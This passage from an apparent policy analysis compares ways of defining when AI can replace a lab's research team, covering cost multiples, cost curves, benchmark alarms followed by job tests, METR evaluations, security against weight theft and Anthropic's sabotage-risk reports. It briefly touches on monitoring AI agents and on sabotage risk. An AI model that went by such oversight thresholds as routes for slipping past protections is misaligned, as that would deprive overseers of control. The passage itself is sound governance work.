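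Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for the whole field but ties it to "researchers at Google". Other developers must either guess what Google's teams cost and can do or use their own teams as the benchmark. To guard against theft, the industry could agree on one reference team, with costs taken from the highest-paying laboratory, so that every developer would have to protect the same model at the same time.

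The pay rise changes the answer but not the model. The model is no more useful to a thief than before, so the earlier "no" was as wrong as it is in the 20-times case. The laboratory, however, now has more reason to use AI because its researchers are more expensive. The economic definition therefore indicates fairly well how tempted a laboratory will be to hand its research over to AI, but it is a bad guide to how much harm the weights could do elsewhere. A fall in pay could even take a model back below the level. Fixing the team's cost at its value in a stated year, adjusted for inflation, would prevent that.

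### Stating a cost multiple

Anthropic's "within a factor of 5" is the simplest improvement on "approximately comparable". It leaves less to argue about, and the results in the table do not depend on which firm has the model or on the pay rise. Like any numerical limit, it has a sharp cutoff, so AI at 4.9 times the cost of people counts but AI at 5.1 times does not.

Choosing the cost multiple is harder. For a laboratory's own use, a reasonable starting point is the ratio of its spending on computing to its spending on staff (nine in the example above). The multiple should be higher for theft. If security takes two years to build, the earlier formula for cost parity gives a multiple between 9 and 100, depending on how fast AI gets cheaper. At 100, a cost clause is hardly worth having, and a laboratory might as well start building security as soon as AI can do the job at all.

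### Reporting a cost curve

A cost curve would show how much of a team's work AI can do at each price, instead of giving one yes-or-no answer. A laboratory would take a fair sample of the team's work, have AI do it to the usual standard, and record the cost relative to that of people doing the same work. The figures below are invented examples for two models released six months apart.

| Share of the team's work | Cost of the first model relative to people | Cost of the second model relative to people |
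|---|---|---|
| The easiest half | 0.05 times | 0.02 times |
| 80% | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |
| 95% | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| All of it | cannot do it | 20 times |

Under Google DeepMind's definition, neither model has reached the level. The curve shows that the second model can do the whole job and would reach the level if it cost less.

Different protections could also begin at different points. Close monitoring of AI agents might start when AI does half the work for less than people cost, and the strongest security when it can do all the work at any price a government might pay. Anthropic's policy already says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding protections.

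The curve is expensive to produce, because people have to judge a great deal of work. Its shape also depends on how the laboratory counts shares, since 95 per cent of the hours may leave out the few decisions that matter most. The last row is still the hardest to measure. The laboratory would still have to judge whether AI had reached full replacement, but the curve would give it something to report before then.

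### A benchmark alarm and then a job test

A laboratory could also run a cheap benchmark first and pay for an expensive test of the whole job only if the model scores high enough. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would no longer automatically trigger stronger protections, but Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations.

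Under this design, a low benchmark score can rule out replacement with little testing, and a high score leads to a better test instead of a false conclusion that AI can replace workers. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 roughly fits this pattern. The model did substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, which would have prompted the better test, but METR still doubted that it could do the whole job.

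The weakness is that every new model may soon pass the first stage, which would leave the laboratory entirely dependent on the job test. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did so well that METR could not use them to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded from other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. For instance, it had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

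That test is slow. Evaluations of three successive Mythos models came out on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, so a three-month trial of one model would have ended after the next had appeared. A laboratory could instead keep a standing trial in which each new model replaces the last, while the team's work and the judges stay the same. When it had to decide about a new model, it would then know how well the previous one had performed.

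What to use as the alarm is a separate choice. Of all the indicators that Toner and colleagues list, they mark three as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now:

- how long a task AI can complete, which METR's time horizons track
- how fast AI training techniques are improving
- what the researchers themselves report

The first gives earlier warning, because abilities exist before they are used. The other two describe what is happening inside a company but may lag behind. None of the three tracks cost, so a laboratory that relied on them would have to add prices before it could apply a replacement definition. Another of their suggestions, which is closer to measuring replacement, is to compare how much computing goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people. That would show whether managers trust AI's judgement enough to use scarce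 chips on it.

While the job test is running, the laboratory has to decide whether to assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in late 2025, when it was finding it harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. It promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed. Taking a precaution before the answer is known works well when the precaution takes as little work as a report, but a company is much less likely to slow its research for years to build security that it may not yet need.
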